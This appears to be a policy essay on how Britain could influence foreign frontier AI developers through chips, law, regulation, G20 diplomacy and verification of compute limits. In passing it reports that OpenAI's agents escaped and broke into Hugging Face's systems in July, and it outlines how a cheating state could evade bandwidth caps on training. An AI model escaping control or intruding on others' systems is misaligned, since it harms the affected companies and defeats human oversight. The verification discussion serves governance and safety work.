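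On 7 December, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026) announced contracts worth £146.8 million with Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, an Oxford company whose processors calculate with light. The government had planned to award the money in the summer. The three contracts together are worth less than the order Anthropic had reportedly discussed with Fractile. If Fractile ever has to choose between pleasing Anthropic and pleasing the government, it will have a stronger commercial reason to please Anthropic.

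Ministers can also block takeovers. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer needs approval before taking more than 25 per cent of a company that does sensitive work in any of 17 fields, including AI and computing hardware. Ministers can examine smaller stakes that bring influence over a company, as well as purchases of designs or patents. They can forbid a deal, attach conditions or undo it afterwards. In 2022 they ordered Nexperia, a Dutch firm with a Chinese owner, to sell most of its holding in a chip factory at Newport in Wales. Vishay, an American company, later bought the factory.

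The Act covers changes in ownership or control, so ministers cannot use it to make a British company stop supplying a customer. It also does little about a company that keeps its owners but hires all its new engineers in California. Several American funds can together own most of a start-up without any of them reaching 25 per cent. Ministers would also hesitate to block an American buyer, because they want American investment and access to American models.

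### Could a specialised firm become a chokepoint?

Narayan made the optimistic case when Sovereign AI invested in OLIX, saying that "Countries that build chips will build leverage." ASML is a serious precedent. It was once a small firm with larger Japanese rivals, and it became indispensable by solving one very hard problem that its competitors gave up on. Memory bandwidth may be a similar problem. If Fractile's chips really were ten times as fast, developers would design their data centres and perhaps their models to suit them, which would make changing supplier harder every year.

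If Anthropic relied on British chips to serve its customers, Britain could benefit without threatening anyone. The company would have a reason to argue in Washington against cutting Britain off, as Coleman and Lawrence hope, and it might also try harder to keep AISI informed.

However, the government's own targets do not aim at a chokepoint. The target in the announcement of the OLIX investment is 5 per cent of the world market for AI chips, which would bring in $50 billion a year. That would be a great success for British industry, but customers could still buy from the suppliers of the other 95 per cent. Leverage would require a part, however small, that nobody else could make.

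The usual objection is that successful British firms get sold before they reach that point. Google's purchase of DeepMind is the best-known example, and SoftBank's purchase of Arm was far larger. In Martin's article, Dan Howl of BCS, the professional body for computing, asked what would happen when start-ups began "getting bids from New York and California". He thought the British market was too small to support the best companies as they grew, and suggested working with Europe to give them a larger one.

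A firm can also be sold because it has failed to become indispensable, as Graphcore was. The Bristol company designed AI processors that many people in Britain hoped would rival Nvidia's. It never won enough large customers, partly because developers had written their software for Nvidia's chips, and in 2024 SoftBank bought it for a reported $600 million, less than investors had put in. Blocking the sale would have kept Graphcore in British hands but would not have made AI developers any more dependent on its chips.

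The government could make a sale harder by offering a company public money in return for a golden share, which lets its holder veto certain decisions. It already has such shares in BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce, where they limit foreign control. Founders would resist because American investors pay less for a company they cannot freely sell, and a start-up that disliked the terms could take private money instead. The government would have the best chance of getting a golden share early, before a company had other offers.

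Even a veto over ownership would not make ministers willing to withhold the product. They now help chip designers sell abroad. The Hardware Plan offers start-ups advice on export licences and loans to support foreign sales, which is sensible because the industry must export to survive. American officials seem untroubled. The International Trade Administration, which promotes American exports, tells companies that British sovereign AI is "about leverage, not control", and that the British government accepts it has no technology industry without American firms.

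One part of the plan, £18 million for research into hardware security, might influence developers without any leverage. Britain is strong in this area because of CHERI, a processor technology from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, an American research institute. Attackers can often make an ordinary program read or change memory that it should not touch. A CHERI processor attaches limits to each reference to memory and checks them every time the program uses that reference, which rules out many common attacks. A frontier developer could use such processors to help protect its weights from theft. CHERI's designers have published it for anyone to use, so Britain could not withhold it, but a developer in California can adopt it more easily.

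## Can British law reach developers based abroad?

Parliament can set the terms on which Anthropic sells Claude in Britain, although ministers cannot make Anthropic buy Fractile's chips. Britain can have this kind of influence without making anything that developers need. How much influence it has depends on how much a company wants British customers, and on whether the company can comply with a British rule by making changes only in Britain.

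### When a rule changes the model itself

A company that faces a new national rule can follow it everywhere, make a separate version for that country, or stop selling there. It will usually do whichever costs least. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University,
named the first outcome the Brussels effect in 2012. Her conditions for it include a large market, a regulator able to enforce the rule, and a product that is expensive to make in different versions for different countries.

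The cost of making a separate version of an AI product for one country depends on which part of the product a rule concerns. Turning on an extra filter for users in that country costs very little. Giving a finished model further training costs more but is still affordable. However, if a rule required developers to leave dangerous biology out of the training data, a separate version would need its own full training run. No company would do that just for Britain, so developers would have to obey the rule worldwide or leave the British market.

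Developers can easily launch a model on different dates in different countries. Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a month, 4 per cent of it in Britain, and expects a new model to raise its revenue by a tenth. If Britain required a month of tests before launch, delaying the launch everywhere would cost the developer $100 million, delaying it only in Britain would cost $4 million, and leaving Britain would cost $480 million a year. The developer would therefore accept the tests but delay the launch only in Britain.

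A testing law could still have some effect abroad, because British testers would examine the same weights that everybody else uses. If they found a serious fault, the developer would have little reason to fix it only in Britain. But by then the model might have been on sale in America for a month.

### Can developers split compliance by country?

Schwab and colleagues summarise a dispute over how far the Brussels effect applies to AI. Christoph, writing in 2026, argues that AI compliance is divisible in a way that data protection was not. To satisfy the EU's privacy law, companies rebuilt the systems that collect and store personal data, and then had no reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere but give European customers fuller risk assessments and disclosures. Producing two sets of documents is cheap because the expensive part,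 the model, is already built.

Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, since rules on reducing their risks may eventually require changes to the model itself. Even then, the EU could shape what developers do only if it specified the changes early enough. Iradukunda argued in 2025 that companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models would follow it worldwide. The code's safety measures already apply to the model itself rather than to the products built on it, so adapting a model for each market would be expensive.

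The code is the best available test of the two arguments. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, alongside the voluntary code (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). Under the code's safety chapter, developers of the most powerful models must look for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. They must also test for these risks, decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and report serious incidents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign but must still obey the Act.

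Iradukunda seems to be right about the tests, because a developer that tests a model for Europe learns about the model it sells everywhere. It is much less clear that the code has changed any model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published safety policies on similar topics, and California made such policies compulsory soon afterwards. The evidence would be better if a developer had retrained a model, or held one back worldwide, and given the code as its reason, but none is known to have done so.

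The evidence that companies withhold products from Europe is clearer. In September 2024 Meta released versions of its Llama 3.2 model that could interpret images, under a licence that excluded people and companies based in the EU. Meta objected more to European privacy rules than to the AI Act, but the release shows that a developer can exclude one region and still offer its model elsewhere.

The code also has less legal force than its detail suggests. Schwab and colleagues note that the EU has since removed the European Commission's power to make a code binding on everyone, so this one applies only to companies that sign it. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's shorter and vaguer duties, but they can choose how.

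### How much of the market is British?

Britain would find it harder than the EU to make developers change a product worldwide. It lacks "the EU's market-shaping power", according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

As a rough estimate, Britain might contribute between $400 million and $1 billion of every $10 billion a leading American AI developer earns in a year. The lower figure is based on Britain's share of world output, which is about 4 per cent excluding China, where these developers do not sell their models. The EU's share is a little over a fifth. Britain's share of AI spending is probably higher than 4 per cent, because it is a rich, English-speaking country with many banks and law firms. The upper figure is based on Google, which earned about a tenth of its revenue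 in Britain in the mid-2010s, when it still published the figure.

That is enough money for a developer to accept tests, reports and some filters, but not enough to persuade it to give up a profitable capability worldwide or fall months behind its rivals. Larger fines do not help much. Under the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on harmful online content, the communications regulator Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue. But a company can avoid future fines by leaving Britain, so the government can threaten it with little more than the loss of the British market.

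Open models are even harder to control through access to the British market. Anyone in Britain can download a Chinese model's weights without becoming the developer's customer. Parliament could regulate the British companies that host or use such a model, but the developer might have no British revenue to lose.

### What other countries have made compulsory

Schwab and colleagues studied what countries without a frontier developer had put into law. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched the laws, official guidance, strategies and draft bills of 20 jurisdictions, including Britain, Japan, Brazil and the EU. They kept 101 documents that dealt with general-purpose AI or its particular risks, and sorted their individual provisions into four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Where a full search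 found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

Sixteen of the 20 had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22 per cent of all provisions were in binding law. The gap was widest for testing and verification, where six of 136 provisions were binding and 90 allowed or required organisations to assess themselves.

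According to the study's summary, no jurisdiction outside the EU places a binding duty on developers to have their models evaluated. However, the detailed findings count Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as such a duty on the company that built the model. No developer in the sample had a binding duty to report serious AI incidents except under EU law.

Britain has many provisions, but they compel little. The researchers counted 44 across the four areas, one fewer than in Australia and more than twice as many as in India. Many of them commit the government to monitoring risks itself. Britain also has six definitions of general-purpose AI or something similar, none of them in binding law. Similarly, Britain set up an institute to test models but gave it no statutory powers.

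The count is a limited measure of influence, since it covers what documents require but not how companies respond. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there treat ministry guidance as an order, so a voluntary rule can have more effect than it appears to. The framework also draws partly on the EU's AI Act, which helps the EU score well. The researchers excluded national security law, under which Britain might act against a dangerous model.

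### The missing AI bill

British governments have preferred to regulate AI at the point of use. The medicines regulator deals with AI in medical devices, for example, and the Financial Conduct Authority with its use by banks. Ritchie and colleagues trace this approach to 2018. In its 2021 AI strategy, the government admitted that regulators might contradict one another or duplicate each other's work, but it kept the arrangement in a 2022 policy paper and added common principles. More than two years after Labour promised to regulate the most powerful models, ministers have not introduced a bill.

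In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), one speaker said a reason for the delay was that Britain fears holding back growth and sees Europe as a warning. The speaker added that ministers were legislating on cybersecurity across the economy but had hesitated to do the same for AI safety.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, makes the most detailed recent demand for a law. After ten evidence sessions, the committee concluded that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses and public bodies that use their systems, which often cannot see how a model works and are badly placed to prevent harm. Besides the new regulator, the committee asked for a dedicated AI bill, bans on the most dangerous uses and strong penalties. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month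 deadline to answer MPs and peers*, reported that the committee's 20 recommendations include a duty of due diligence on both developers and those who use their models.

A due diligence duty could influence how companies build models, because a developer would have to look for foreseeable harms before selling one. But most of the committee's examples are about how AI is used, such as to profile prisoners or recognise faces in public places. A police force can stop using a system without its developer changing anything.

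Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence would have little direct effect on frontier developers, since none of them trains its models in Britain. A backbencher's bill also rarely becomes law without government support, and ministers would not back this one. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that they were considering narrower measures against risks to national security. Six days after presenting the bill, Sobel, who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, said in the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that no country had an adequate approach to AI.

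Lord Holmes's bill has made more progress. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but the general election ended its passage shortly afterwards, and he reintroduced it in March 2025. One clause would require anyone who trains an AI system to give the new AI Authority a record of the data and copyrighted material they used, and to assure it that they had consent. The clause includes no method for checking this when a model is trained abroad.

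When OpenAI's agents escaped in July, a British regulator could have demanded little from the company. Chi Onwurah wrote to Narayan on behalf of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate. Britain has general duties to report data breaches and disruption to essential services, but according to evidence from Schwab and colleagues, it had no binding duty for developers to report serious AI incidents as such.

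Parliament can regulate foreign companies that serve people in Britain, and its data protection and online safety laws already do. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was therefore too pessimistic about the law when it warned in November that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and outside Britain's "jurisdictional reach". It also recommended using several kinds of law together, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

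Enforcing British law against developers based abroad is harder than writing laws that cover them. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for failing to answer its requests for information. 4chan, which has no British office, refused to pay and had already sued Ofcom in an American court. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have offices, staff and large customers in Britain, so they would find a British order much harder to ignore.

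Prime Minister Burnham is seeking international principles, the proposed Manchester Compact, before deciding on a dedicated British bill. He told MPs that his four principles should start "a conversation about global guardrails", according to Byrne's transcript. One is that developers should report incidents quickly. Parliament could require this of companies that sell in Britain without waiting for other countries to agree.

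### What British rules have changed so far

Britain has sometimes changed technology products far beyond its borders. In September 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, brought in a design code for online services that children are likely to use. The code required high privacy settings by default and discouraged features that keep children online. Companies had a year to comply. In the weeks before the deadline, YouTube turned off autoplay by default for under-18s, TikTok stopped sending teenagers late-evening notifications, and Instagram made new accounts private by default for under-16s.

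The companies made many of these changes worldwide or in several countries. The timing suggests that the British code mattered, but the companies seldom credited it and American politicians were also pressing them about children's safety, so it was probably one cause among several. The changes were also cheap, popular with parents and simpler to apply to everyone. In 2022 California passed a law modelled on the code, but judges blocked much of it after companies sued.

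The dispute over Grok in January 2026 involved a frontier developer directly. Users were asking Grok, the chatbot that Musk's AI company runs on his social network X, to undress people in photographs, including children. Ofcom opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. Two days later X announced that it would stop all users from using Grok to edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. It also said it would block users from generating such pictures in countries where this was illegal.

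X therefore applied one restriction worldwide and another country by country, in one announcement. It was also under pressure outside Britain, since Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok and California's attorney general had opened an investigation. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said he was proud to "stand up to the richest man in the world" and see the British position upheld in practice, apparently a reference to this dispute. As X described them, both changes restricted what users could do with Grok, and neither required retraining the model.

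In early 2025 the Home Office reportedly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted files that customers had stored online, including files belonging to people abroad. Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest encryption option, but only from British customers. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand after American objections, though newspapers later reported a second order aimed only at British users' data.

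### Rules that touched training

British data protection law has briefly affected what data developers train their models on. In June 2024 Meta postponed its plan to train AI on public posts by British users of Facebook and Instagram, after the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) asked it to address privacy concerns. Meta resumed in September with a simpler way for users to object. The same month, LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, suspended training on British users' data after the ICO raised similar concerns.

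This counts as influence in the strict sense, because the companies changed what they were doing in response to a British regulator. But the effect was small. Ireland's regulator was pressing Meta about European users at the same time, British posts are a tiny part of a frontier model's training data, and Meta's delay lasted about three months. The ICO could act because the data came from people in Britain, but it had no say in how Meta used the rest of its data or which abilities it gave its models.

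Copyright law affects training much more widely, and so far it has mainly discouraged companies from training in Britain. At the Labour conference in autumn 2026, Narayan said that British copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He argued that this, together with the shortage of data centres and energy, amounted to a ban on superintelligence, so there was no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), John Buyers of the law firm CMS said that Narayan was overstating the position. A developer may train on material that it owns or has licensed, and one that copies without permission risks being sued by the owners but has probably not committed a crime.

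Even if Narayan were right, a law that stops developers from training in Britain would not affect how they train abroad. Getty Images, a picture agency, ran into this problem when it sued Stability AI in London for copying its photographs to train an image generator. Breese reports that Getty accepted by the time of the trial that there was no evidence of training in Britain, and dropped the part of its claim about training.

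Getty also argued that the finished model was an unlawful copy that Stability had brought into Britain. If Getty had won, British copyright law would have applied to models trained anywhere, as long as someone supplied them in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected the argument because the model's weights did not store Getty's pictures, though the judge later allowed Getty to appeal on this point.

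In 2025, Parliament considered a more direct way to reach training done abroad. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, proposed requiring developers with British customers to disclose which copyrighted works they had used. The Lords voted for versions of her proposal several times, but the government defeated each one in the Commons. The effects of disclosure would have been hard to confine to Britain, because writers suing in the United States could have used the same list of training data.

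### American retaliation and withheld products

Developers might weaken the effect of a British law by asking Washington to oppose it, as Leicht expects them to. The longest-running example of such opposition concerns Britain's digital services tax. Since 2020 Britain has taken 2 per cent of the British revenue of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces, which brings in about £800 million a year. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on American chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American companies. The threat over chips was serious for Britain because its AI computers depend on Nvidia.

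Canada dropped its digital tax in June 2025, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Britain kept its tax in the trade agreement it reached with the United States that May, but the tax was reportedly one of the American complaints when Washington suspended the Tech Prosperity Deal in December.

Threats over online safety rules have been more personal. In December 2025 the State Department imposed visa bans on five Europeans it accused of promoting censorship, including two Britons who run groups campaigning against online hate and disinformation. During the later Grok dispute, a Republican congresswoman threatened to propose sanctions on Britain if it blocked X. Ofcom investigated X anyway, so such threats do not always work. But they make each new rule riskier to introduce, and ministers have to weigh the benefits of a reporting duty for OpenAI against a possible tariff on British cars.

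Companies can also put Britain at a disadvantage by launching products there late. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, blames regulation for existing delays. He cites a GovAI study which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU.

These figures are weak evidence against a frontier AI law. Britain had no such law and still missed or waited for 7 per cent of releases, presumably because of its other rules or the companies' commercial priorities. The EU's figure is only four percentage points higher, even though it has the AI Act, stricter platform rules and two dozen official languages. The average may hide a more serious problem, though, since a month without a new cybersecurity model could do more harm than a year without a new video generator.

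### Narrow rules and borrowed rules

Supporters of legislation reply that Parliament could choose duties that developers have little reason to fight. Ritchie and colleagues propose that a flexible regulator set general principles for the most advanced AI development instead of detailed technical rules. Parliament could also copy duties that developers already have elsewhere. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report critical incidents, and the EU requires risk assessments. A British law that accepted the same documents would cost the companies very little, and they would find it awkward to describe it as an attack on American business.

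A British rule copied from California would change nothing at first, because the companies already obey the original, but it would become useful if the original disappeared. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override them. If California's duties fell while Britain's remained in force, developers might continue publishing their safety policies and reporting incidents to keep their British customers. Matching rules in Britain, the EU and South Korea would cover more than a quarter of the world economy outside China, which is far too large a market for a company to leave.

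The government has begun with a narrow bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules that protect essential services such as energy and water from cyberattacks. On 7 September, researchers and politicians at an event in Parliament called for a licensing system for advanced AI and for AI safeguards in the bill (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*). In a written statement on 12 October, Narayan said that Britain could not "rely solely on the companies" to manage the risks, and promised to consider how the bill could help (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

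A week later the government proposed an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as finding out how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and preventing them from recurring. Smith, who opposes the clause, thinks it goes much further, and that a developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever it is based, if an energy company or data centre uses its AI model. Ministers could then inspect the developer, test its systems, require it to test its models and punish it for refusing.

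If Smith is right, the clause would give ministers a legal power over foreign developers that no British AI law has given them before. It would work through customers that developers want to keep, and would be easier to defend in Washington than a general AI law because it is tied to power stations and hospitals. A company could still avoid it by refusing to sell to essential services, which would leave Britain's most important networks without the best defensive tools. Ministers would therefore have to use the power carefully.

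The clause may be weaker than Smith fears. On 18 November, a month after the amendment appeared, the business committee still listed the lack of statutory access to models as a gap in British law. The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, and Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) described it four days later as still going through Parliament. Ministers also have to consult the industry and write secondary legislation. That legislation will probably determine whether a developer in San Francisco has to test its model before a British power company can use it, or only answer questions after something goes wrong.

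## Can Britain bring the United States, China and other states to an agreement?

British law can change how Anthropic deals with a British power company, but the American and Chinese governments can tell their own developers what they may build. If Britain persuaded both governments to accept the same limits, that would affect frontier models more than British testing or laws could. British governments have been trying to do this since 2023, and made more progress in the first year than they have since.

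### From Bletchley to Paris

Rishi Sunak invited China to the Bletchley summit although some members of his own party objected. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the summit's declaration, as did the European Union. It warned that frontier models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised more meetings, but it required nothing specific of any developer. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, agreed that states should help test models before release.

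The United States announced its own AI safety institute during the summit, and Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada set up theirs within about a year. China has never joined the network that links these institutes.

Bletchley also led to the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026, though the American government reportedly withheld its support from the second. Bengio also co-chairs a 40-member scientific panel at the United Nations, which presented its first report in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) records that experts at a meeting that month saw the two reports converging on the same risks, including biological threats and cyberattacks. But the UN panel's chairs declined to recommend policies because they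 thought this would politicise its evidence. Britain has helped give governments a common description of the dangers, but each still decides for itself how to respond.

Companies promised more at the second summit, which Britain and South Korea held in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised that before the next summit it would publish a policy stating which risks it would treat as intolerable and how it would test for them. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

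The Seoul summit is the best evidence that British diplomacy has changed what developers do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published the kind of safety policy that signatories promised there, so it probably made little difference to them. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI had not, and all five published one afterwards. By METR's count, twelve of the twenty signatories had a policy by late 2025. But writing a policy is much easier for a company than delaying a launch, and no company is known to have cancelled a model because of a threshold it set after Seoul.

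No one could enforce the promises either. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks before publishing a safety report on it, and 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its promises, which Google denied. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise of its own to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It argued that stopping alone would help nobody while its competitors carried on. An agreement between governments could remove that excuse, because it would bind the competitors too.

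In February 2025, France held the third summit in the series that Britain had started. About 60 countries, including China, signed the Paris summit's main agreement, a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but Britain and the United States refused. The British government said the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not properly address national security. The United States had a different objection, with Vice President JD Vance warning in Paris against paralysing the technology with regulation, according to The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*. Some critics suspected that Britain had simply followed the United States, but ministers denied it.

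### The Manchester Compact

Prime Minister Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. It would rest on four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office sets out in everyday language:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
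- The public can be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Governments could turn the second and third into rules fairly easily, since anyone can check afterwards whether a company reported an incident on time or let the experts in. The first is much harder, because AISI said in its letter to the prime minister that there was no reliable proof that current safety methods would work on more powerful systems. A developer could therefore sign up in good faith and still not know whether its next model complied. The fourth is too general to require any particular change to a model.

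AISI is to publish details of new international standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which gives it about a fortnight from the announcement. Britain then takes over the presidency, but its own leaders' summit, in Manchester, is not until 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham hopes for agreement there but accepts that governments may have to start applying safeguards sooner. Anthropic announced three versions of Mythos in the five months to September 2026, so a standard drafted in the spring may not suit the models on sale by the autumn.

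Burnham came to the subject recently. In September he told reporters that warnings from people who knew the technology had made him think again, though he did not want to become a "doom-monger" (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). By 30 November he was warning that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting, adds that he admitted he had needed persuading to give AI its own Cabinet minister, and mentions disagreements within the government over the plan.

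According to the same account, Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20. At the London summit of April 2009, leaders turned an existing forum of financial officials into the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates rules for banks and markets. The board agrees standards that governments then write into their own laws, though it cannot compel any country to do so. AISI's standards could work the same way, with each country's regulators applying them to the developers under their jurisdiction.

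But by the time Brown's summit met, banks had failed in several countries and the American government wanted stronger rules as well. Burnham is asking governments to act before a comparable disaster. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that a crisis could produce the coordination that ordinary diplomacy has not, and recommends preparing for one. If this is right, a draft that the G20 rejects in 2027 could still be useful, because governments in a crisis tend to adopt whatever workable plan already exists.

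Two smaller shocks have not persuaded the American government to accept international rules. Burnham suspects that AI tools enabled a recent cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Around the start of September, the chair of the Financial Stability Board told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability, according to The Next Web.

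### What the G20 has already agreed

The G20 works by consensus, so any member can block a text. The texts it agrees are not binding, but The Next Web points out that their wording still matters because national governments cite it when they act at home. In 2026 the United States held the presidency and used it to get its own wording agreed first.

Before G20 ministers met in North Carolina on 1 and 2 September, a White House official said the United States would press members not to set up new organisations to oversee AI development, and Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public safety. All members then backed the Carolina Principles, which favour innovation, existing regulators for each industry, and rules aimed at demonstrated harms instead of hypothetical ones (TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026)).

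Britain agreed to the Carolina Principles less than three months before proposing its compact. Burnham worries most about AI that improves itself beyond human control. This has not happened yet, and an American negotiator could call it hypothetical. President Trump has called warnings that AI could threaten human existence a "HOAX", but he has also acknowledged some of the risks, as Burnham noted.

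The two texts can be reconciled in places. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, which is a demonstrated harm, so a duty to report such incidents fits the principles well. Independent checks would not need a new regulator, because CAISI in America and AISI in Britain already carry them out. It would be harder to agree on whether the checks should be compulsory. Tanner and colleagues explain that Trump's June executive order expressly rules out any mandatory licence.

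American policy is also less settled than the principles suggest. Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* describes rivalry between the Commerce Department and the White House's science office. Officials were still debating whether to create an AI body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump, opposed it. Since the American government might create such a body at home, it could accept more international checking than it did in September, but Britain has no obvious way to settle this dispute.

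### Direct talks between Washington and Beijing

In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, written for Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but needs the United States and China on board. Burnham says Britain's ties with both, and with the EU, make it an "honest broker". In support, he told the UN General Assembly in September that Britain is America's closest ally, works with China, India and Brazil, and sits on the Security Council (reported in *Burnham*, Teknisk Ukeblad).

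Being America's closest ally both helps and hinders Britain in brokering an agreement with China. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same visit to New York also produced news of a British–American partnership on AI in defence. Chinese officials may reasonably wonder whether a country that relies on the United States for its security could be neutral about American compliance.

The United States and China have also begun to talk directly. Axios reported in September that they had agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, reported in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". One of the two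 governments Burnham most needs to persuade has thus stated a position very close to his central principle.

Agreement on the phrase commits the two countries to little, since a government can favour human control without accepting a limit on any model. If American and Chinese officials do agree on something specific, Britain would not have caused that agreement, but it could make it harder to evade by helping to extend it to the rest of the G20. Developers in other countries would soon matter too, and a developer could avoid a limit at home by training its model in a data centre abroad.

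Britain has helped broker an agreement between larger powers before. In 1963 Harold Macmillan helped bring the United States and the Soviet Union to a treaty that banned most nuclear tests. He had worked towards it for years and could offer scientific advice that both sides respected. However, Britain also tested nuclear weapons, so it had to be a party to the treaty. A treaty on training frontier models would not require Britain's participation in the same way, because nobody trains them there.

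The developers may be more willing to accept limits than their governments. Demis Hassabis, who has called for common safety tests, said that a slightly slower pace would be good but "would require some coordination". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he wished there were five to ten years to prepare, but that enforcing a slowdown against geopolitical rivals would be very hard. In July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, by tomsmilton, cites all these statements. The speakers risked little by making them, since each made a slowdown conditional on something that did not exist. But the statements do show that each side lacks a way to know whether the other is keeping its word.

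### How one side could check the other

If the United States and China agreed that for one year nobody would train a model with more than 10^27 operations, ten times the Californian threshold, they would first have to count the chips to check each other. Few factories can make advanced AI chips, and only three companies make most of the fast memory that goes into them, so production records would give a rough total. Inspectors could compare this with the number of chips in declared data centres. Electricity use and cooling would also reveal large hidden sites. Tens of thousands of missing chips would matter a great deal, but a few thousand would matter little, because 3,000 H100s would need more than two and a half years to perform even 10^26 operations. China's growing production of its own chips makes the count harder for American inspectors to check.

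Inspectors would also need to find out what the declared chips are doing. One proposal is for each chip to keep a tamper-proof log, including occasional digital fingerprints of the weights it is working on. Inspectors would pick a small number of chips at random and ask the owner to account for what the logs recorded. If a country had a million chips and secretly used 30,000 of them for a banned run, inspecting 150 would give a 99 per cent chance of picking at least one that took part (1 − 0.97^150). But the method works only if the owner cannot forge the logs, and no AI chip on sale today keeps logs that a hostile government would trust.

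Another proposal is to limit how fast each group of chips can send data out, using a device on its cables. This would allow inference but make it impractical to train one model across many groups, because each group has to keep sending the others its adjustments to the weights. For a trillion weights at two bytes each, one full set of adjustments is 2 trillion bytes. A group serving 100,000 users at once, at 80 tokens a second each and about four bytes a token, sends out only about 32 million bytes a second. If the device held each group to that rate, one exchange of adjustments would take over 17 hours. A training run on 17 trillion tokens, processed 60 million at a time, involves about 280,000 exchanges and would take more than 550 years.

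A determined cheat could cut the 550 years to a little over one by using a method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. It lets groups of chips exchange adjustments about 500 times less often, and compressing the adjustments would cut the time further. A cap on traffic would therefore slow a secret run but not reliably prevent it.

Inspectors could also check the inference itself. A sealed recorder would copy what goes into and comes out of a data centre. Inspectors would then rerun a random sample of the recorded requests, with the declared model, on a machine both sides trusted. If the answers matched and the recorded requests accounted for nearly all of the chips' working time, little time would be left for secret training. The machine would have to reveal nothing except whether the answers matched, because the owner would not let a rival's inspectors see the model's weights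 or customers' messages.

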